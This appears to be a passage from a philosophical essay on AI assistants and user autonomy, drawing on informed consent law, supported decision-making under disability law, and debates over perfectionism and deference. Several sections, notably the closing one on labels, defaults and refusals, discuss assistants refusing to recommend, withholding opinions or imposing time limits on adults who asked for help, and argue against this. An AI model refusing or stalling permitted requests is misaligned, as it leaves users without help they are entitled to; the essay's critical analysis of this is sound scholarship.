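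Clicking "agree" before using an assistant is consent only in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense, because few people read the terms. If companies applied the *Montgomery* test to their assistants, they would tell a user what a reasonable person in his position would want to know, such as how often the assistant misreads blood tests and whether anyone pays for it to recommend a product. They would tell him this when he asks about his blood test, because a warning he read a year earlier will hardly affect what he does.

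The adviser's influence is harder to remove, because someone has to decide which options to present and how. In the statin example, the assistant wrote that ten people in 100 would have a heart attack or stroke without the tablets and seven with them. It could have written that statins cut the risk by 30%, which describes the same benefit but sounds like a much better reason to take them. It offered three options and left out a scan of his arteries, which some doctors would suggest. Doctors influence patients in these ways too. Publishers of decision aids can have outsiders check the text against published standards before patients see it, but an assistant writes new text for each user. The runner's best protection is probably to take his preference to a doctor, who may frame the choice differently.

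### Giving up the decision

Patients can decline information and leave choices to their doctor. The Supreme Court said in *Montgomery* that a patient may decide not to hear about the risks, just as she may ignore the leaflet in a box of medicine, and that a doctor needn't discuss them with someone who has made this clear. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* lists both a right to know and a right not to know. Some patients also prefer to ask the doctor to do whatever she thinks best. They still have to authorise the treatment, but they can do so without weighing the options.

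This is a strong reason to think that deferring on a decision can be legitimate even when values are at stake. A patient who says "you choose" has chosen who decides, but the choice is his own only if he knows there is something to decide. Someone who doesn't realise that he could manage without a statin hasn't waived the decision. Elwyn and colleagues note that some patients are wary of taking part and decline at first, so it makes sense for a doctor to explain that there are options, and offer help with them, before accepting a refusal as final.

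An assistant could treat "just tell me what to do" the same way. It could tell the runner in one sentence that either choice is reasonable, recommend a statin on the assumption that avoiding a stroke matters most to him, and let him correct that assumption. This would respect his wish for an answer and take him ten seconds to read. Refusing to recommend anything until he had worked through all three steps would itself be paternalistic.

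But a waiver to an assistant is different, because the assistant hasn't examined the patient and doesn't have a doctor's legal duties. A waiver to a doctor also covers only one treatment, and the doctor has to ask again before the next, whereas someone who tells an assistant "you decide" every day may never be asked again. These differences hardly matter when choosing between two similar brands of painkiller. But if the runner would rather not decide about a drug he may take for the rest of his life, he has good reason to leave the decision to his doctor rather than an assistant.

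## Supported decision-making and relational autonomy

Informed consent requires a patient who is able to decide. A woman with mild dementia can't always follow her own bank statement, and a court that tested her ability to manage money might appoint someone else to do it. Disability law has developed an alternative, *supported decision-making*, in which other people help a person make her own decisions. It rests on the idea that someone can need a great deal of help and still run her own life.

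### Autonomy that depends on other people

Early feminist philosophers often distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to describe a "self-made man" who needs nobody. Many later feminist philosophers have kept the ideal without requiring self-sufficiency. *Relational autonomy* is the view that autonomy depends, causally or by its nature, on relationships with other people. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar sorted feminist criticisms of autonomy into five kinds in the introduction to their collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000).

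The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal from constitutive accounts of relational autonomy. On causal accounts, relationships help people become autonomous or prevent them from doing so. Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships", for example with parents, teachers and friends. A girl whose parents often asked her opinion may grow into a woman who knows her own mind, and she will still know it after they die. On constitutive accounts, a person's social circumstances are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that shape one's life, so a slave lacks autonomy however well he reasons.

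Suppose the woman with dementia has a nephew who goes through her bills with her every month. A court order also lets him block any payment he dislikes, though he never has. On a causal account, he may have made her more autonomous, because she understands her bills better after his visits. On Oshana's account, she lacks autonomy over her money because he has the final say. Pettit similarly objects that a kindly master still dominates others because he can interfere with them, even if he never does.

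On both accounts, a person can depend on help and still govern herself. The woman's inability to budget alone doesn't show that she has lost control of her life, since it matters more whether the help leads to decisions that are her own. On a thinner account such as Uma Narayan's, a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive impairment and nobody has coerced her. This is a sensible way to stop governments from interfering with most adults, but it could exclude a woman whose dementia gets worse.

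### Article 12

The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities put a similar idea into law. Article 12 gives people with disabilities *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to act on them, for example by marrying, signing a contract or controlling one's own money. The article also obliges states to provide access to any support people need to exercise their legal capacity. Most countries have ratified the Convention, but the United States has not.

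In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets what the article requires. It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's decision-making skill and varies between people. States commonly remove people's legal capacity when they think those people lack mental capacity, based on a diagnosis, the bad consequences of a decision, or a test of whether the person can understand and weigh information. The Committee rejects even this last kind of test, which clinicians use for informed consent, as grounds for removing legal capacity. It argues that such tests presume an assessor can see accurately into another person's mind, and that states apply them in a discriminatory way. For example, many adults without a diagnosis sign loans they don't understand and keep control of their bank accounts.

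The Committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions, in place of guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to decide for them. It also wants decisions to follow a person's "will and preferences" rather than her "best interests". If the woman with dementia pays for a choir she seldom attends, a guardian might ask whether the money is well spent, whereas a supporter would ask whether she still wants to belong. When serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

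Support must also be free or nearly free, and the person must be able to refuse or end it at any time. Outsiders need a way to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring her wishes. One aim of support is to build her confidence and skills so that she can manage with less of it later. This is similar to the test of retained ability, but the Committee lets her decide whether to pursue that aim.

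### How a support agreement works

People have always asked friends and relatives for help with decisions, and most of this help needs no paperwork. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia. After a 15-day emergency commitment, Saks could either sign herself into hospital voluntarily or contest her commitment at a court hearing. She meant to contest it, but her father, a lawyer, urged her to sign because she might otherwise have to report a commitment every time she applied to practise law. She came to think he was "exactly right".

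A formal agreement puts this kind of help in writing so that banks and hospitals will recognise it. The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) was the first such law in the United States, and by late 2024 eighteen states and the District of Columbia had one. Under the Texas law, an adult with a disability chooses another adult as her supporter. On a standard form, she marks whether she wants help with food, clothing and housing, with health, or with money. Both sign in front of two witnesses or a notary.

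The form states, "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me." The supporter may help her get relevant information, understand her options and tell others what she has decided. He must act in good faith, stay within the agreement, be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. Either can end the agreement. It also ends if the state finds that he has abused, neglected or exploited her, or if a court appoints a guardian. The law covers only adults whom courts would not consider incapacitated, so the woman with dementia could probably use it now but might lose it as her illness progresses.

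### A prosthesis for thinking

In 2009, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared a supporter to an artificial limb. A prosthetic leg does some of the work of a leg, while the runner decides where to run. A supporter can do part or even all of a person's reasoning without replacing her ideas with his own. Silvers and Francis explained the limits of this help by comparing it to racing, where a sprinter may use blades but not wheels, because wheels replace running with something else. In the same way, they thought, a supporter should simulate the thinking the person can't do herself and keep his own personality out of it.

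McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, object that a race bans wheels to be fair to the other runners, whereas nobody loses when a patient gets better help with a decision. They add that most people think things through with others and choose whom to consult partly because of who those people are. Saks, for example, wanted her father's judgment rather than a neutral copy of her own. McCarthy and Howard prefer the image of an octopus, whose arms explore with some independence while the brain coordinates them.

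Their own account draws on Pettit. A supporter may contribute ideas, but he must not be able to commit the person to something unrelated to her outlook. By this they mean her lasting attachments, interests and dislikes, whether or not she can state them as values. She endorses a decision if:

1. the supporter can justify it publicly in terms of her outlook;
2. she has had a chance to contest both the decision and his role;
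3. nothing she does looks like an objection.

She should also get regular chances to say whether he is still the right supporter, and she needn't give reasons for dropping him. These conditions suit people who couldn't go through the steps of reflective endorsement. The third condition gives little protection to someone who rarely objects, so McCarthy and Howard want others, such as a doctor or social worker, to question decisions that don't seem to fit her.

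### Dignity of risk

A supporter who follows a person's wishes will sometimes help her do something unwise. In the late 1960s Bengt Nirje ran a group in Sweden in which people with and without intellectual disabilities planned outings together. He told the members without disabilities to let the others make their own decisions, even mistaken ones. In 1972 Robert Perske named this principle the *dignity of risk*. He argued that overprotection stops people from becoming all they could be, and that there can be "crippling indignity in safety". He was defending prudent risks, and he thought carers would have to learn a new skill, judging which risks are prudent.

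The UN Committee similarly says that protecting people from undue influence must respect their right "to take risks and make mistakes". If the woman with dementia wants to give £60 to a donkey sanctuary, a supporter should tell her that this would leave her £25 until Friday, and then help her send it if she still wants to. If it would leave her nothing for food, the supporter should say so more than once and might ask whether she would give £20 instead.

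### What the evidence shows

The largest body of research concerns mental health care. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles on helping patients take part in planning their treatment. Eight of the 13 studies that measured psychiatric symptoms in general found significant improvements, though some only compared patients with their own earlier scores. None of the six studies that compared depression symptoms with usual care found a significant difference. One of seven comparisons of quality of life favoured the patients who had help. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, and several had too few participants or had trouble putting the help into practice. The review also included ordinary shared decision-making, so it can't show what supported decision-making achieves alone.

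In *The Quality-of-Life Benefits of Assisted Decision-Making*, Friedman analysed interviews conducted from 2016 to 2023 with about 6,000 Americans with disabilities. People with assisted decision-making were more likely than those under full guardianship to be safe, have friends and choose their own goals. However, the assisted group included people under limited guardianship, and courts probably impose full guardianship on people with greater impairments. Friedman adjusted for some differences between the groups, but an interview study can't rule out others.

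Evidence on dementia is much thinner. *Priorities for supported decision-making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* (Sussman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on two focus groups, one with three people with dementia and one with eight relatives. Trends in State Courts' *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2023) suggests that for older people with dementia, support may delay guardianship but not prevent it. The delay also helps because a supporter who later becomes guardian will already know what the person likes and values.

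### Undue influence

Supporters can take over decisions without meaning to. Kohn points out that supporters' own preferences affect which facts they mention, which options they think realistic and how they report the person's decision. The review *Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities* describes people who took part in decisions about moving into care but did not feel that they were deciding, and who submitted to the advice of relatives and staff.

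Kohn worries mainly about deliberate abuse. She describes a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject. After a quarrel, the person says he never wants to see the friend again. The supporter then drops the subject and blocks the friend's number. In three states the law lets supporters enforce a person's decision without involving him again, so he may never get the chance to change his mind.

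The right to end the agreement may not help much. A person who depends on the support can't easily do without it, and some states make ending it difficult. Alaska, for example, requires two witnesses or a notary. Kohn adds that people who truly need such support often have difficulty noticing or reporting abuse, and that most of these laws hold supporters to a lower standard of care than Texas does. Whitlatch and Diller (2022) list isolation and a shrinking circle of supporters among the particular difficulties for older people. Having several supporters reduces the danger because each can notice what the others are doing.

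### Whether someone must sometimes decide for her

The UN Committee wants to abolish substitute decision-making, and says that building up support alongside guardianship is not enough. It originally described substitute decision-making as a system in which the state removes legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. A later corrigendum changed "and" to "or". A court-appointed representative who faithfully followed the person's wishes might have fallen outside the original definition, but the corrected one covers him if the court could appoint him against the person's will. The Committee has since kept its position, and the International Disability Alliance (2025) reports that it told North Korea to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making.

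Iriss' *Supported decision making* (2023), a review by a Scottish social services charity, concludes that the law will probably have to keep some forms of substitute decision-making. A person in the last stage of dementia may give no sign of what she wants, and then somebody has to act. The Committee would say that whoever acts is interpreting her will, not deciding for her, so the dispute is partly about words. But it matters in practice whether they must first look for her wishes or can simply do what they think is good for her.

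The disagreement is sharper when a person's clear wish would ruin her. If a caller has tricked the woman into sending him her savings, the Committee can allow others to step in, because it counts deception as a sign of undue influence. If nobody has deceived her and she wants to give the money to a neighbour, the Committee seems to accept that she may. That position is persuasive if she understands what she would lose, but much less so if she has forgotten that the money pays her rent. England and Wales take a middle course under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires people to try to help her decide before treating her as unable to. If she still cannot decide, others may do so in her best interests.

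### An assistant in the supporter's place

The Texas form gives a fairly clear idea of what an assistant could do for the woman with dementia without deciding for her.

| Task | Supporting her | Deciding for her |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Says in plain words what a gas bill charges and how she could pay it | Mentions only the payment plan it thinks best |
| Reminding | Tells her on the day she chose that the rent is due | Brings up the cost of her choir every day until she leaves |
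| Putting her wishes into words | Turns "I don't want this magazine any more" into a letter and reads it back to her | Adds reasons she never gave, or sends the letter before she has heard it |
| Budgeting | Shows that a £60 gift leaves her £25 until Friday | Moves the £60 into savings because she spends too much |

Paying bills goes beyond what a Texas supporter may do, since the form covers only information, understanding and communication. Paying them needn't count as deciding for her if she has chosen which bills to pay and can stop the payments, as with a bank's standing order. The Committee also encourages people to plan ahead, so she could write down now what she wants the assistant to do when she finds choices harder. But McCarthy and Howard's third condition becomes risky here, because someone who has forgotten an arrangement won't object to it. The assistant should therefore ask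 her about it from time to time, and another person should look at the answers.

Recent research on assistants for people with cognitive disabilities is mostly about communication and access to services. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a longitudinal case study of the use of Amazon's voice assistant in Down syndrome. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites a study in which autistic people preferred language models to colleagues for help with communication at work, because the models were always available, seemed neutral and kept things private. The paper also criticises most such tools for teaching disabled people to adapt to everyone else. Its own tool is a practice chat with an AI character, designed to help non-autistic people understand other ways of communicating.

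Assistants may also carry professionals' assumptions into their advice. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts in judging how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders need. The models rated themselves as much more intellectually humble than the experts rated themselves, but these ratings were unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were. The models also repeated the experts' narrowly medical view of these conditions. An assistant that tells the woman "you know best" may therefore still treat her mainly as a diagnosis.

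*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) presents a design that keeps a person in the supporter's role. In its comic-strip scenario, Alex, a peer specialist, struggles to find benefit programmes for Sam, who uses the service. A chatbot gathers the information while Alex and Sam talk. The woman's nephew could use an assistant in the same way.

If she used only the assistant, she would lack two things that a support agreement provides. The first is a person she picked because he knows her. Saks's father knew the rules for lawyers and how much his daughter wanted to become one. An assistant that has handled the woman's bills for two years will have more information about her spending than most relatives do, but it won't detect that she has stopped going out, or that a new friend is always there when she makes a payment. The second is a legal duty to be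 loyal to her and avoid conflicts of interest. Under Texas law a supporter is an adult who has signed an agreement, so software can't be one, and its provider has signed nothing that would impose this duty.

Human supporters have limitations that an assistant lacks. A nephew may be impatient, live far away or hope to inherit, and some people have nobody to ask. The Committee's idea of support is broad enough to include a bank that explains its accounts in understandable language, so an assistant can be useful support without being a supporter. If the woman has someone she trusts, she could name him in an agreement and let the assistant do the daily work. Once a month he could review the assistant's payments with her and ask whether she still wants each one.

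## The objection that these tests impose an ideal of self-reliance

A supporter of the woman with mild dementia should help her do what she wants, even if she wants to do less for herself than she could. Other users can ask for the same treatment. The programmer who no longer writes code unaided enjoys her job. If someone tells her she has lost power, she can answer that she never wanted to write code alone, any more than she wants to grow her own wheat.

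Her answer is part of a broader objection. Whether losing an ability is bad for someone depends on what she wanted to keep, and the tests for disempowerment seem to assume that everybody wants, or should want, to work out their own opinions and make their own choices. Many people don't. Some follow a religious teacher on moral questions, some settle every big decision with their families, and some find decisions exhausting and would rather spend the effort elsewhere. If an AI company trains its assistant to withhold answers from these people, or a regulator requires it to, a stranger is deciding, in the name of their autonomy, how they should use their minds. The standard also seems uneven, since few people call a chief executive disempowered when her staff draft her letters and plan her day.

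### Neutrality and perfectionism

*Perfectionism* is the view that some ways of living are better than others, and that governments and others may promote them whether or not people want them. Its main rival is liberal neutrality, which holds that a government shouldn't justify its policies by claiming to know which way of living is best. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that free people will always have reasonable disagreements about religion and the good life, so laws on basic matters need reasons that people can accept despite them. Rawls counted Kant's and Mill's ideals of autonomy among the views people may reasonably reject. In his view, citizens need equal rights and a vote, but they may decide how far to think for themselves in the rest of their lives.

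Joseph Raz took the other side in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that shaping one's life through one's own decisions was part of living well, at least in modern societies. Stoljar explains that Raz also thought the state should promote sound moral ideals, and so must provide the options people need to live autonomously. Raz mostly ruled out coercion as a way of promoting autonomy because coercion invades it.

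Raz also originated the argument for preemption, so his ideal can't require people to work everything out for themselves. A sailor who always adopts the harbour master's forecast can still be the author of her life. In later work he added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, which is true of the weather but not of choosing a husband. So even a perfectionist about autonomy can welcome a great deal of reliance.

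The dispute has reached AI policy. *Ezra Klein, Self-Harm, and Liberal Perfectionism*, published in Liberal Currents, responds to a New York Times column in which Klein wanted regulators of social media and AI companies to consider human flourishing. Klein presented this as a break with liberalism, which he associates with neutrality. According to the article, liberals have always felt a need to promote flourishing, even when they disagreed about what it was.

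Rawls's principle limits governments, not companies. A company may sell an assistant that answers every question with another question, as long as customers know what they are buying and can choose a different one. The objection becomes serious for companies when a few of them serve nearly everyone and all adopt the same ideal.

### People who don't fit the ideal

The legal scholar Carl Schneider made a similar complaint about medicine in *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998). He drew on surveys and patients' memoirs to argue that many patients, especially very sick ones, want information but don't want to make the decisions. He said bioethicists had begun by defending a patient's right to decide and had drifted towards treating it as a duty, an idea he called "mandatory autonomy". An exhausted patient may sensibly think that her doctor will decide better than she would.

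Disability scholars add that nobody is self-reliant. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter had severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone depends completely on other people in infancy, and that many do again in illness and old age. According to an essay in The Philosopher, feminists have long observed that the "autonomous" man can devote himself to intellectual work only because someone else cooks his meals.

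The sociologist Michael Oliver pointed out that professionals tended to measure independence by whether people could wash, dress and cook unaided, whereas disabled people understood it as control over their own lives. In this sense, someone who dresses in 15 minutes with a helper and goes to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours alone and is then too tired to go out. Oliver's point supports a lot of reliance on AI assistants, but it also makes the terms of that reliance important. A disabled person who employs a helper can give instructions and dismiss the helper. People who depend on each other also have reasons to treat each other well, while an assistant's provider loses little if any single user leaves.

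Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, warns that a theory of autonomy can itself invite paternalism. She criticizes constitutive accounts like Oshana's, which imply that oppressed people lack autonomy by definition because autonomy requires decent social conditions. If so, we can no longer object to coercing them on the usual ground that it violates their autonomy. Coercion could even count as increasing their autonomy if it gave them new options. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, had argued on similar grounds that no such account can identify whom to protect from hard paternalism.

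Khader imagines Lydia, who has come to enjoy straightening her hair and being agreeable, both of which sexist and racist norms demand. Taking these things away might help women in the long run, but Lydia would lose something she cares about, and a theory that counts only her new options can't account for that loss. Khader adds that people who seem mistaken about their own interests are often right about consequences that outsiders can't see. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* gives a related example, in which some Western feminists attributed religious women's choices to "false consciousness".

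A company could treat its users in the same way. If handing over judgments is a sign of weak autonomy, then a user's request to hand one over counts for less, and insisting on it seems to confirm that the user's autonomy is weak. Sharma and colleagues come close to a contested ideal when they hold that each person must discover their own values, a view they base partly on the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. A Benedictine monk or an Orthodox Jew may believe that his values come from God, through a tradition he has a duty to learn.

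### What people say they want

The best evidence that people want to hand over decisions comes from medicine. In a survey of 2,765 American adults conducted alongside the 2002 General Social Survey, 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Among 8,308 patients at the University of Chicago's hospital, the figures were 97% and 67%.

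The share of patients who want to defer varies widely. In *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment*, 60% of 304 people with high blood pressure preferred a passive role. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, which used the same questionnaire, 8% of 71 kidney transplant patients did. *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that most patients wanted to share decisions. Patients gave more passive answers when asked about decisions in general than about a specific treatment. On average, 60% had the role they wanted, and most of the others wanted more say than they got.

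Patients who hand over a decision also keep a role in it. In *Examining chronic care patient preferences for involvement in health‐care decision making*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, those who wanted the doctor to decide noted that they would still have to consent. All of them wanted to know their options and take part in the discussion.

Surveys suggest that people are more cautious about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that people are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them. *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, by the consultancy EY, found that 16% of people worldwide had recently used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and that people most wanted this for familiar, low-risk tasks. In a May 2026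 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, reported in eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* (2026), 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals used AI agents, but 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot.

YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026) shows that 8% of American adults favour AI recommending how people should vote, and 73% oppose it. For definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans, 18% were in favour and 59% against, and for investment advice, 39% were in favour and 34% against. These answers are about what AI should do for people in general. Even if most people dislike AI giving medical advice, that is no reason to refuse it to a patient who wants it.

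Sharma and colleagues offered a lasting desire to defer as one explanation for users' high ratings. The medical surveys suggest that this desire is real but conditional. Many people want to hear the options and give their opinion, and then let somebody competent choose. An assistant that only announces a verdict doesn't give them this, nor does one that refuses to recommend anything. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to assistants, because they lack a doctor's licence and legal duties.

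### Replies

One reply is that the tests can set a minimum level of independence without holding up self-reliance as an ideal. Rawls reasoned similarly about religious sects that want to keep the modern world away from their children. He thought the state could require the children to learn their rights and enough to support themselves, but could not require them to value autonomy as a guide to life. The tests could likewise require users to notice when an assistant fails without requiring them to admire people who do everything themselves.

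Khader's dispute with Stoljar shows how this reply can go wrong. Stoljar argued that women need the freedom to reject oppressive norms, and that nobody need force them to use it. Khader answers that if this freedom matters because women would live better by using it, it is strange to value only the opportunity. A defender of the threshold needs a different reason for it, such as protecting people from mistakes. That would justify keeping the ability to spot a wrong bill or find another source of advice, but not making someone practise moral reasoning because a reflective life is better.

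The tests can also apply the user's own standards. Suppose a Muslim woman asks an assistant what the scholars of her school of law hold about mortgages. She isn't trying to form her own view, so she needs an accurate report of theirs. An assistant that asks what she thinks about interest has misunderstood her request, and one that mixes in its own opinion has wronged her more seriously. This answers the objection well when people have settled standards, but less well when they have never thought about how much to rely on an assistant, or when the assistant has helped to shape their standards.

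Being able to stop using a bad assistant seems useful on almost any plan of life. It is similar to what Rawls called *primary goods*, things such as income and basic liberties that people need whatever else they want. Hardly anyone's idea of a good life includes loyalty to one software company. Some plans do involve giving up the power to leave, but even institutions that prize obedience are careful about this. The Catholic Church normally requires a year as a novice and at least three years under temporary vows before a monk or nun can take permanent ones. By then they know from experience what they are giving up, and they have had several chances to leave.

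Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, replies differently because she accepts perfectionism, holding that people flourish by developing and using core capacities for thinking, caring, creating and exerting their will. In her view, losing a skill such as basket-weaving or coding may be harmless, but weakening a core capacity always makes a life worse. Her argument resembles the familiar Everest example, in which much of the value of reaching the summit comes from climbing, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses that value.

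Ferdman applies this to people who let assistants organise their lives. Someone who forms a plan has to decide between options, fit the plan around other people and take responsibility if it fails. Someone who follows an assistant's plan does much less of this. She therefore thinks following the assistant's plan is worse, even if the plan is good and fits the person's values perfectly. Since few people will resist a tool that is always available, she argues that designers and society have a duty to make assistants that encourage people to become independent planners. Her suggestions include time limits and presenting assistants as tools for practising planning.

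This is the most candid defence of the ideal, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the ideal, because Ferdman assumes perfectionism here rather than arguing for it. Her view is also more permissive than it first appears, since she accepts that handing over planning is harmless if it frees a person to use the same capacities elsewhere. A father who lets an assistant plan his week so that he can write songs with his daughter may be flourishing by her standard. A designer couldn't tell whether he is without knowing how he uses the time he saves.

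### How exposed each test is

| Test | What it assumes people want | How exposed it is to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True beliefs about the matter they ask about | Slightly, except on questions of value and for people who would rather not know |
| Trustworthiness | A source that doesn't work against them | Hardly at all, since the demands fall on the provider |
| Endorsement on reflection | To live by standards they would accept after thinking | Moderately, since some people don't value reflection |
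| Reversibility | To be able to change their minds | Slightly, since some people choose to bind themselves |
| Retained ability | To be able to cope when the assistant is absent or wrong | Slightly for noticing failures, and heavily for skills the user doesn't care about |

People who want to hand over the most have the strongest interest in a trustworthy provider, because they are the least likely to notice one that exploits them. The objection therefore does not excuse hidden advertising or flattery. It applies more strongly to the endorsement test when the test demands longer reflection, and most strongly when somebody rejects a user's considered "yes". The Deferential Wife's critics reject hers, and Khader's warning about outsiders' judgment applies to them.

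The test of retained ability is the most open to this objection because it requires the user to do something. Even a minimal version may require practice she would rather avoid. That requirement is easiest to justify when other people depend on her. The programmer's customers are entitled to expect that she can find a fault in their software, whatever she thinks about self-reliance.

### Labels, defaults and refusals

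Much of the objection's force depends on what someone does with a test. A researcher who labels a pattern of use as potentially disempowering needs evidence and a clearly stated standard. Some labels that Sharma and colleagues used depend on how much the user defers. In their tests of training methods, a direct answer to a user who had handed over a value judgment counted as disempowering, whereas a refusal might not. Their grading software sometimes gave identical advice different grades because one answer included a phrase like "but you know best". In their main study, they detected no case in which a user's value judgment had actually become distorted, though they probably missed some.

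Such labels do little harm in a research paper, but they matter more if companies train assistants on them. Sharma and colleagues suggest making empowerment a training signal, which might teach an assistant to withhold opinions from people who want them, or to add a polite phrase about the user knowing best.

A default needs a different justification, because an assistant has to answer somehow when a user hasn't said what kind of help she wants. The designer can defend a default if most users would choose it, if the company is open about it, and if users can easily change it. The medical surveys support an assistant that mentions the options, asks what matters to the user and then gives a recommendation if she wants one. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI "choice engines" could correct people's biases while preserving their freedom to choose. But a designer who counted the wish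 to defer as a bias could use such a system to gradually weaken it. Koralus fears that AI nudging of this sort could become "soft totalitarianism". Ferdman's time limits would be easier to defend as a setting that users can turn off.

Refusing a clear request needs the strongest justification. Danger to somebody else can be enough, and so can good evidence that the user is a child or has misunderstood what she is asking for. Sharma and colleagues themselves think that a user's immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis. A school may give pupils a tutor that offers only hints because doing the work would be good for their minds, but that reason is not enough for an assistant to refuse an adult.

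Suppose a man asks an assistant to write the full text of a message to his girlfriend. A researcher may count the request as a scripted message. By default, the assistant may ask what he wants to tell her. If he answers "just write it", the assistant should write the message, unless the conversation shows that she has asked him to leave her alone.
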